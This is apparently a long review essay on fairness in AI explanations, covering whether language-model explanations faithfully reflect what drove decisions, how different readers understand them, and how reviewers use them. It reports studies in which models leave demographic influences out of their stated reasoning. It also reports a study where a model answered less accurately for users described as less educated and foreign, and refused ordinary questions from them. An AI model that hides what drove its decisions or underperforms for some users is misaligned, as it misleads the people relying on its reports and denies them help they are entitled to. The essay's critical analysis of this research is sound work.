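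The disclaimer is also stronger than the evidence supports. The forest didn't receive race as an input, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that other features in this dataset can reveal it.

The narratives had a 250-word limit, so disclaimers left less room for explanation. For the same 50 non-white applicants, the narratives mentioned 14.7% of secondary features (those outside the top three) when race was disclosed and 28.0% when it was withheld.

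These percentages represent small counts. The dataset has eight features, and only three remain after removing race, gender and the top three, so 14.7% is 22 mentions in 50 narratives and 28.0% is 42. Disclosing race reduced the average number of these features mentioned per applicant by less than half a feature. The published averages imply a share of 26% for white applicants with race disclosed, which suggests an 11-point gap between the groups, but that gap isn't among the significant results.

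Disclaimers probably explain only part of the drop in mentions of secondary features. Of the 50 narratives for non-white applicants, 31 had no disclaimer. Even if those 31 contained all 22 mentions, they would average 0.71 per narrative, compared with 0.84 when race was withheld. Disclosing race may have changed the narratives in other ways, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

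### Health and tone

Language models can also cite a disclosed attribute as a reason for a prediction that didn't use it. The prompt for the student data stated that the forest hadn't used health, but gpt-4o-mini still mentioned it in 28% of narratives for students in poor health and 2% of those for other students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as having affected the result. Relabelling healthy students as having bad health raised the share of narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%, one of the strongest results in the study (corrected p < 0.001).

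The other highly faithful model, gpt-4.1, wrote about girls and boys in different tones. The researchers measured tone as the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total of both. The student narratives scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and relabelling the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. In a narrative with 20 positive or negative words, changing one from positive to negative lowers the score by 0.1, so the average difference amounts to less than one word. The study didn't test whether readers would notice the difference.

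The study's versions of gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 date from July 2024 and April 2025, and newer models now exist, including Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers used to check their manuscript. Newer models will probably misread fewer SHAP scores, so the Saudi result matters most to organisations that use small or old models. It is less clear that newer models will stop adding disclaimers, since the model that added them most was already very accurate.

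### Names swapped without a baseline

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler set-up without attribution. The prompt describes a person and a decision, such as a rejected job application, and asks a language model to justify the decision. Veldanda wrote 80 templates on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each with two versions that differ only in the person's demographic details, signalled by the name. Five language models answered both versions, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

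The study compares each pair on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, sentiment, hedging and reading level, and reports significant disparities on all eight, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². However, these p-values contain almost no information about demographic bias, because Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference within each pair was greater than zero. The test discards pairs with no difference, so every remaining number is positive. Any 400 positive numbers, however small, would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, and the study reports 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ for four of the measures.

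The effect sizes have the same problem. Veldanda divides the average absolute difference by its standard deviation and calls a result of 0.8 or more large. If the differences were pure noise, following a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, their absolute values would have an average of 0.80σ and a standard deviation of 0.60σ. The effect size would then be 1.3, which is higher than the study's largest, 0.86.

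A useful baseline would be the difference between explanations for two names from the same group. A language model may word its answer differently even when one white man's name is replaced with another's. If explanations for two white men differed in length by 28 words on average, and those for a white man and a Black woman by 30, only the extra two words could be evidence of bias. Veldanda reports an average difference of 29.9 words but no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of that difference is related to demographics.

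The ranking of the language models is also doubtful. Explanations by Qwen3 32B differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Sometimes Qwen3 wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda limited every answer to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed the model's preliminary reasoning before measuring the rest. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, it may sometimes have left almost no room for the explanation.

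Signed differences are more informative because random variation cancels out in the average. The table shows how much longer the explanations were for the second group than for the first, and how many more distinct reasons they contained. Asterisks mark the results that Veldanda reports as significant.

| Comparison | Templates | Pairs | Words | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 21 | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
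| White people, racial minorities | 29 | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Younger, older people | 15 | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Christians, Muslims | 8 | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |

Women got longer explanations with more reasons, and Muslims got fewer reasons. But four of the 25 results in the full set are significant, and about one would be significant by chance. The paper doesn't state whether it corrected the p-values. If it didn't, the result on reasons for Muslims (p = 0.032) would no longer be significant after correction. The five models also answered the same templates, so the 40 pairs on religion represent only eight different situations. The longer explanations for women are worth a second study, but they aren't yet a reliable finding.

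None of the signed differences by race was significant, but a modest gap remains possible. If lengths varied as much in the racial comparisons as in the whole study, the 95% interval for the difference in length runs from about 14 words shorter for minorities to 10 words longer.

### Explanations of a model's own decisions

Organisations can also use one language model to both make a decision and explain it. Researchers then have no attribution to compare the explanation with, so they change one fact in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that fact.

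Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

This type of test goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues wrote ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that a model could use to rationalise a biased choice. Matton and colleagues reran 30 of those questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured how much each fact affected the answers and how often the explanations cited it. Both GPT models' explanations consistently left out social identity, whether or not it had influenced the answer.

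Sometimes the hidden influence was caution rather than prejudice. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which of them was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had made the model less likely to choose, but it didn't include this in its explanation.

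More recent models leave out such influences too. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loans and university admissions. They wrote two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic, and counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited that characteristic in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where this changed the decision. In the rest, it justified opposite decisions with the same debt figures.

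In these tests, all the unmentioned gender biases favoured women, and all the unmentioned racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Most were between two and six points. Men and members of the majority were therefore more likely to be refused because of their group but given a different reason. Other models or tasks could show the opposite pattern.

The models also differed in how openly they discussed race. Grok mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. But mentioning race doesn't make an explanation faithful. In the loan task, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant.

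These studies show that explanations often omit the influence of group membership, but none of them measures whether explanations are less faithful for one group than for another. Arcuschin and colleagues count a characteristic as mentioned if it appears in the reasoning for either version of an application. Counting the two versions separately would show whether a model omits the influence of gender more often when it writes about women or about men.

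*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* by Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared bias in five models' reasoning with bias in their answers. Across 11 types of bias, the correlation was mostly below 0.6. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to find out which groups it treats worse.

Self-explanations contain some information about how a model behaves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a language model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This test measures what a reader can learn from an explanation, so running it separately for cases about women and men would be a good way to compare groups.

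*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, which conflicts with an assumption behind the usual faithfulness tests. A difference between one explanation for a woman and one for a man could therefore be random variation, so a comparison between groups would have to repeat each case several times.

### Stated reasoning in different languages

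The evidence on language is more direct. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four small models the same exam questions in eight languages and let them reason in writing before answering. They then replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. If it did, the answer depended on the written reasoning.

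The change affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba on questions of knowledge, such as medicine or world religions. The researchers suggest that a model can often produce the answer from its training in English, so its written reasoning makes little difference, but that it has learned less in Yoruba and has to rely on the reasoning. The web collection they used to compare languages contains almost three trillion tokens of English and about 43,000 of Yoruba. They found no such overall trend on mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer in any language.

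By this measure, Yoruba speakers get more faithful explanations than English speakers. However, the models produced usable reasoning and an answer for only 35% of the questions in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English, and the results might have been different for the rest. When the researchers excluded combinations of model, subject and language with fewer than 30 usable answers, the trend on knowledge questions was half as steep but still significant. More faithful reasoning is also not more accurate, because a model that follows its reasoning also follows any mistakes in it.

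Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a different pattern on school mathematics. They changed a number in the last sentence of a model's reasoning and counted how often the model then gave that wrong number as its answer. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 12% of the time in English and between 40% and 61% of the time in the ten other languages. A shortage of training text can't be the main reason for this gap, because the rate was 59% in Chinese and 60% in Swahili.

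The pattern also depends on the model. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 copied the wrong number more often in English (52%) than in Swahili (33%), and two Qwen3 models rarely did so in any language. An organisation's findings for one model and language may therefore not hold for another.

A third study, *More Capable, Less Faithful* by Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), found small differences between languages. The researchers gave six models mathematical problems, some of them unsolvable, in English, French and Greek. They used a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model recognised a problem as solvable, then compared this estimate with the verdict in its written answer. The two agreed 69% of the time in English and 73% in French and Greek for Qwen3-4B, and 54% in English and 50% in Greek for Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier was trained to predict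 the correct answers, not what the model believed, so some of the disagreement in each language may reflect how well the classifier worked in that language.

A model can rely on its written reasoning and still leave out something that influenced it. Resck and colleagues cite tests in several languages where models almost never mentioned misleading hints in their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unmentioned biases in three languages with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In English, they found six significant biases, four of them unmentioned. They found one unmentioned bias in Arabic and none in Russian. These are too few cases to tell whether the model left its biases unmentioned more often in one language than in another.

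## How the same explanation serves different readers

Suppose a lender tells every refused applicant that the length of the loan "added 0.28 to your risk score". A statistician will compare the figure with the other scores, but another applicant may mistake it for a 28% chance of default.

Studies of readers measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Understanding means being able to answer questions about the model correctly, such as which entry on a loan application counted most against the applicant. Trust is how far the reader believes the model. A good decision is one that turns out right, such as when a loan officer overrides a mistaken refusal. Contesting a decision means noticing that something is wrong with it, such as an outdated account balance, and knowing how to object. An explanation can raise trust without improving understanding, decisions or the ability to contest them.

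### Readers who have studied AI

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed giving engineers and ordinary passengers of self-driving cars the same explanation and comparing their reactions. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with 96 students from a university AI course and 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet while three robots crossed boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in plain language, one just announced its next move, and one displayed the algorithm's raw numerical ratings of the possible moves. Nobody told the participants what the numbers meant or which move each one rated.

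The students and the online workers ranked the robot that gave reasons about equally. The students' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot with the numbers were 2.15 times those of the workers, while the workers' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were 1.99 times those of the students. These two differences are largely one result. The study allowed no ties, so if two groups agree about one of the three robots, the group that ranks the second higher must rank the third lower.

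The students also found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements (p = 0.002), yet rated the robot that displayed them as more intelligent (p = 0.011). Ehsan and colleagues conclude that people with a background in AI can be more prone to over-trust numbers. That seems right here, because even a student who recognised the type of number couldn't have checked it without labels.

The researchers planned the comparison between the groups as the study's main question, and they matched the groups on age and education. But everyone in one group attended the same university, and the study measured only perceptions. It didn't test whether either group could predict a robot's next move, so it can't show who understood more.

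### Readers who enjoy hard thinking

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) measured the decisions of 199 people in the United States, who were shown pictures of meals and asked to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time, always because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could have noticed that one was missing.

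When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its explanation made the best choice 3% of the time, compared with 18% for people without any AI. The figure rose to 9% with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

They also split the participants at the median score on a four-question test of "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. The table shows how often each half was right when the AI was wrong.

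| Correct choice | Need for cognition | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient and replacement | high | 2% | 11% |
| Ingredient and replacement | low | 3% | 6% |
| Ingredient only | high | 8% | 29% |
| Ingredient only | low | 9% | 26% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more, but the evidence for unequal benefit is weak. They had included the questionnaire to make this comparison, but it wasn't among their stated hypotheses. They also tested each half of the participants separately, and finding a significant gain in one half (d = 0.57) and an insignificant one in the other (d = 0.15) doesn't establish that the gains differ. For the full choice, the gains were 9 and 3 points. The published standard errors are about 2 points for each underlying figure, so the difference between the gains has a standard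 error of roughly 4 points. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. For the ingredient alone, the gains were 21 and 17 points.

The gap in overall performance was much clearer. People with a high need for cognition got 44% of all AI-assisted questions fully right, compared with 23% for the others. But the paper doesn't report how the two halves did without AI, so the gap may have nothing to do with the explanations.

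The two halves also made different kinds of mistakes. When the AI was wrong and its explanation appeared immediately, people with a high need for cognition removed the ingredient it named 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others made more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%). Counting only agreement with wrong advice would have made people who dislike mental effort look like better judges, although both halves found the right ingredient equally rarely.

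Among people with a high need for cognition, forcing improved performance but lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. Trust stayed at 3.93 among the others. A company that chose a design by asking users which one they trusted would probably pick the one that left them worse at catching errors.

### Whose reactions researchers have measured

Neither experiment included many people with little schooling. Of the 191 participants who gave Buçinca and colleagues their details, only 14 had no education beyond high school. Ehsan and colleagues recruited adults aged 25 or under, who on average had some college education. Neither study compared readers by numeracy, first language or disability, all of which could plausibly matter more than how much a reader enjoys puzzles.

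A reader's education may affect how well an explanation serves them. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports earlier findings that gender and educational background affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2024 study by Lünich and Keller as showing that comprehension of complex explanations varies dramatically with the reader's education. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe the study's result as an effect on perceived fairness rather than comprehension, so their summary is weak evidence of a gap in understanding.

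The geographical gaps are better documented. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 99 didn't report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 sampled only Western countries, 9 only non-Western ones and 11 both. Fifty-three included participants from the United States.

Most researchers nevertheless wrote as if their results applied to everyone. Peters and Carman found at least one unrestricted claim about "users" or "people" in 63 of the 87 Western-only studies. They found such claims in 5 of the 9 non-Western studies too, so the habit isn't specifically Western. Their standard was strict, since a single broad sentence was enough for a study to count. The review also covered only papers in English, which probably makes the field look more Western than it is. Still, in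 193 of the 206 papers, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect the results, and 32 of 34 literature reviews contained no comment on the Western samples.

Peters and Carman expect cultural differences because, in psychological experiments, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social roles and circumstances. Most AI explanations resemble the American pattern because they describe what went on inside the model. For an app that recommends exercises, Peters and Carman suggest replacing "Wiski thinks your current level matches" with a sentence about what suited most other users at that level.

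None of the 206 studies tested whether readers in different cultures respond differently to such versions. The psychological research was about human behaviour, and people may not apply the same habits to software. The two sentences about the exercise also make different claims. If the app never compared the user with anyone else, the second would be unfaithful, even if it sounded natural.

### When the language model knows who is asking

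The narratives in the previous section varied with the person described, but if an organisation lets people question a language model about a decision, the explanation may also vary with the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the person asking before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly.

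| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 scored about the same for every user. Claude's score fell 25 points when the Iranian user had little education but only 2 when the American did. A different set of biographies gave a similar pattern, with about 80% for less educated Iranians and 92% for less educated Americans, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual biography. Llama scored lower with any biography than with none, and lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. The significance tests compare its answers for less educated users only with its answers without a biography, which would make a general distraction look like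 a penalty for poor education.

All three models were also significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the user's biography was in imperfect English. Claude refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It declined to say when ovulation usually occurs, replying that this was unrelated to the topics the user had mentioned, such as fishing and cars. The researchers set out to compare education, fluency and country, but they also report that Claude was less accurate for women than for men on the misconception questions. They seem to have noticed this afterwards.

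Some of Claude's mistakes may have been role-play. In several published replies, it wrote in broken English and in the first person, once as a villager who knew little about investing. It had apparently taken the biography as a character to imitate, which is understandable when a prompt is just a biography followed by a question. In other replies, it clearly addressed the user and declined to answer because the subject seemed outside that person's experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures. Much stronger models have since replaced all three models tested, and answering science quizzes is different from explaining decisions. The study is a good reason to test current systems with real users' messages, but its figures can't replace that test.

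### Versions for different audiences

There is an obvious case for tailoring explanations, since most patients have little use for SHAP values but data scientists want them. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi et al., 2026) describes a system that uses the same SHAP values to write separate explanations of diabetes and stroke predictions for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third checks the draft against the SHAP values and can send it back up to twice.

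The table compares the three versions with a simpler alternative, in which the language model Gemma wrote for patients from a single prompt. Reading level is in years of American schooling. The last two columns show how well each text preserved the patient's feature values and the direction in which each feature moved the prediction.

| Version | Words | Reading level | Values | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
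| Data scientist | 232 | 15.7 | 99% | 100% |
| Clinician | 151 | 17.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Patient | 162 | 12.1 | 0% | 70% |
| Patient, single prompt | 154 | 10.4 | 97% | 99% |

The patient version deliberately leaves out the values. This makes it less intimidating, but a patient who never sees which glucose reading the model used can't notice if it belongs to someone else. The 70% score for directions is harder to interpret, because it apparently counts an omission as a failure, as the score for values does. Some drafts were wrong, though. The checking model caught one that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction when both had lowered the risk.

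Plain language doesn't require these losses. The single-prompt version was easier to read and kept nearly all the values and directions. Qwen, the model that writes the texts in the full system, also kept 99% of the directions when it worked from a single prompt. Yet the three language models that Musicco and colleagues used as judges ranked the full system's patient version as the most suitable for patients, so a text can seem suitable even when it leaves out information.

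The patient version also ranks features that a person can change, such as body mass index, an average of 0.62 places higher. This helps someone looking for things to change, but it can suggest that weight mattered more to the prediction than it did.

The accompanying survey can't show whether tailoring works. It had 15 participants, five for each audience, and each rated only the version meant for their audience. Clinicians gave their version 4.7 out of 5 for understandability and 4.1 for trust, while lay readers standing in for patients gave theirs 4.2 and 3.0. These differences could come from the readers or from the texts. The diabetes model was right only 68% of the time, so the lay readers' neutral trust rating may have been more appropriate than the clinicians' higher one.

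Tailoring becomes riskier when a system has to guess what the reader can handle. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) proposes building an "audience model" from a description or persona of the intended readers and updating it during the conversation. In the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a short description of the reader made Claude withhold answers. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends connecting every version of an explanation to the same record of evidence and assumptions. A patient could then look up the glucose reading, though this helps only people who suspect there is something to look up.

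### Equal ability to understand and act

Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations. By this standard, giving people different texts can be fairer than giving everyone the same one. Wording also affects whether readers can act on an explanation. "Your credit score is insufficient" and "50 more points would change this decision" can describe the same refusal, but only the second gives the applicant a target. Social position can matter more than wording. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which members of marginalised groups challenged algorithmic decisions less often because of their social position, even when the explanations were no harder to contest.

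One recommended way to measure epistemic fairness is to recruit people from the affected groups and record whether they can identify the main reason for a decision, know how to contest it, and consider it fair. Perceived fairness is the weakest of these measures, since a soothing but false explanation could raise it.

Knowing how to contest a decision is also less useful than knowing which decisions to contest. A researcher could test whether explanations help with this by planting errors in half the cases. Suppose group A contests 60% of the flawed decisions and 10% of the sound ones, while group B contests 35% of each. Both groups contest 35% of decisions overall, so their contestation rates would be equal even though the explanations helped only group A tell flawed decisions from sound ones.

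Comprehension scores need a baseline for a similar reason. Suppose group A answers 70% of questions about the model correctly without an explanation and 85% with one, and group B goes from 50% to 65%. Both groups gain 15 points, but they still differ by 20. Under Popoola and Sheppard's definition this is unfair, because the groups end up with unequal ability. A lender may not be responsible for a gap that existed before anyone read its letter, but group B still needs a better explanation if its members are to challenge mistakes as effectively as group A.

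Detecting whether an explanation helps one group more than another takes far more people than most of these studies had. If about 65% of answers are correct and each person answers one question, a study needs roughly 700 people in each of four cells (two groups, with and without the explanation) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in how much the explanation helped. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but a study with 199 participants divided between several designs, or with five readers per audience, could miss even a large difference.

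## How unequal explanations affect case-by-case reviewers

A doctor or loan officer who judges one case at a time can correct some of a model's mistakes, and explanations are supposed to help the reviewer find them. In the hypothetical hospital that Dai and colleagues describe, only the explanations for male patients reveal that the model relies on irrelevant details, so the doctor catches more of the mistakes about men than about women.

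For example, suppose the model is wrong for 20% of men and 20% of women, and explanations expose 60% of the errors about men but only 30% of those about women. The doctor corrects every exposed error and changes nothing else.

| Per 100 patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors exposed and corrected | 12 | 6 |
| Errors remaining | 8 | 14 |

The model is equally accurate for both sexes, but women end up with almost twice as many wrong diagnoses.

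This result requires the doctor to read the explanation, recognise a bad reason and change the diagnosis, every time. If each of these happens only 70% of the time, the doctor corrects 34% of the exposed errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and 15.9 errors remain for men and 17.9 for women. In general,

gap in final errors = model's error rate × difference in exposure × share of exposed errors corrected

so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2.

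The calculation also assumes that the doctor leaves correct predictions alone, which doesn't quite fit the example. The model relies on irrelevant details for every patient, so an accurate explanation looks just as bad for the 80 men it diagnoses correctly. A doctor who distrusts the model for all men has to diagnose them unaided, and men benefit only if the doctor is right more than 80% of the time. If the doctor is right 73% of the time, men would be worse off than women despite having the accurate explanations, with 27 in 100 misdiagnosed compared with 20 in 100 women.

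Dai and colleagues call their scenario stylized, and they didn't test it on people.

### The simulated admissions officer

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated the effect of unequal explanations on law-school admissions. No people took part. An imaginary admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation, and decides whom to admit. The researchers assumed these chances of a correct decision:

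| Model's prediction | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 90% |
| Wrong | 65% | 68% |

The researchers kept average fidelity at 85% and varied how far fidelity for each sex was from that average, up to 15 points. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. With 60,000 applicants a year, the researchers estimate that unfair explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions.

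Poor explanations affect the officer in the opposite way to Dai and colleagues' doctor, making the officer slightly better at catching the model's errors. Balagopalan and colleagues assumed this because they thought a strange explanation would arouse suspicion. The harm comes when the model is right and a poor explanation leads the officer to make the wrong decision. Under these assumptions, good explanations are better overall only if the model is right more than about 52% of the time.

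The estimated size of the effect depends on guesses. The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews, but the researchers chose the figures for poor explanations because they seemed reasonable. With these figures, a good explanation raises the officer's accuracy by 2.8 points when the model is right and lowers it by 3.0 points when the model is wrong. If the model is right for 95% of applicants, the net gain is 2.5 points (0.95 × 2.8 − 0.05 × 3.0). At the largest gap, explanations have 100% fidelity for one sex and 70% for the other, so decision accuracy differs by about 0.75 points. That is about 225 extra errors among 30,000 applicants of the worse-off sex, in line with the published estimate. If the researchers had guessed that officers given poor explanations decide correctly 92% of the time when the model is right, instead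 of 90%, there would be about 55 extra errors.

In this estimate, average fidelity stays at 85%, so the better-explained sex gains as much as the other loses. Equalising the explanations would move about 110 errors from one sex to the other and leave the total the same. It wouldn't save 200 applicants from a wrong decision, though it may still be worth doing for fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that only studies with real users can confirm the result.

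### Whether reviewers use explanations at all

Differences in explanation quality hardly matter if reviewers ignore the explanations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites evidence that people can use an explanation to check an AI's answer only if they engage with the explanation enough.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which explanations made little difference. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map explaining it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it, since the heat maps came last.

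Slightly worse heat maps for some patients could do those patients substantial harm, even if heat maps add only 0.8 points on average, because a misleading explanation can do more harm than none. The average covers all the scans, but explanations matter most on those where the prediction is wrong. Heat maps that helped surgeons with some scans and misled them on others could leave the average almost unchanged.

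Some reviewers do respond to explanations. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) changed only the words that an explanation highlighted, and this changed how often people followed the AI's advice.

### Recognising a bad reason

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best test of whether experts can spot a bad reason given by an AI, an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

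The clinicians then saw predictions from reasonably accurate models and from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Another attributed heart failure to overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of each X-ray. The table shows the change in their accuracy from 73%, in percentage points.

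| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

These heat maps, like the men's explanations in the hypothetical hospital, revealed the flaw. They highlighted bones instead of lungs for the model biased by age, and body fat for the model biased by weight. Yet showing them recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

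The gain wasn't statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have done nothing or may have undone more than half the damage. As a rough illustration, a doctor who corrected a fifth of the exposed errors in the earlier example would leave a gap of 1.2 points between men and women instead of 6. At the upper end of the interval, the gap would be nearly 4 points.

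One likely reason for the poor result is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not what the model inferred from them. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age from bone density, and then decide whether age is a bad reason to suspect pneumonia. A sentence stating that the model had relied on age might have worked better.

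Laypeople did no better in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where they rarely caught the AI's mistake even though an incomplete list of ingredients revealed it. More generally, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) concludes that experiments have mostly failed to confirm that explanations help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that many studies found the opposite. It also warns that where explanations did improve decisions, they may only have persuaded people to trust the AI blindly, which works when the AI is usually right.

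### Changing the right decisions

A reviewer who notices that an AI gave a bad reason for a prediction may still misjudge which predictions to reject. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 laypeople to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group also saw highlights on job-related words, such as "research", another saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or pronouns, and a third saw no highlights.

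The highlights came from two simple models that used different words but whose answers matched for all 14 people, so any difference in the decisions must come from the explanation.

People whose explanations showed gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for people who saw job-related words. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they also overrode its recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often. But they weren't any better at choosing which ones to override. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be chance. The AI was right about eight of the 14 people, so someone who always followed it would have scored 57%.

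The explanations changed how the mistakes were distributed between women and men. Without highlighting, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men. Highlighting gendered words reduced this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

The narrower gap does not show better judgement. All six of the AI's wrong recommendations followed the stereotype, labelling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors. With this selection of biographies, every extra percentage point of random overriding narrows the gap for professors by 1.5 points. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each biography would be expected to show no gap and be right 50% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that the explanations shifted the errors without helping people find them.

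For the hypothetical hospital, this suggests a worse outcome than doctors ignoring the explanations. Suppose revealing the bad reasons makes doctors reject an extra 10% of the model's predictions about men, right and wrong alike. They correct two of the 20 errors but overturn eight of the 80 correct diagnoses, so men end up with 26 errors and women with 20. Indiscriminate distrust did little damage in the experiment because the AI was wrong almost half the time, but it would do more with a more accurate model. Doctors may well be more selective than online workers judging biographies, though, since they have other evidence about the patient.

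A newer experiment had more encouraging results, but it tested a different kind of explanation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 laypeople decide whether to grant prisoners parole. The participants decided without AI help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a display of how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. The prisoners were fictional Black and white men and women, and the researchers gave each group the same criminal histories to keep the groups comparable.

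People showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias in their decisions with the display than when they decided alone. Much of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between groups. The display improved fairness only marginally compared with the recommendations alone.

A random number generator set the amount of bias shown, so that amount couldn't help anyone work out which recommendations were wrong. Any benefit must have come from making people more careful in general. That could be useful, but an accurate explanation of a single decision is supposed to help people judge whether that decision is wrong.

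### Patients whom reviewers find harder to judge

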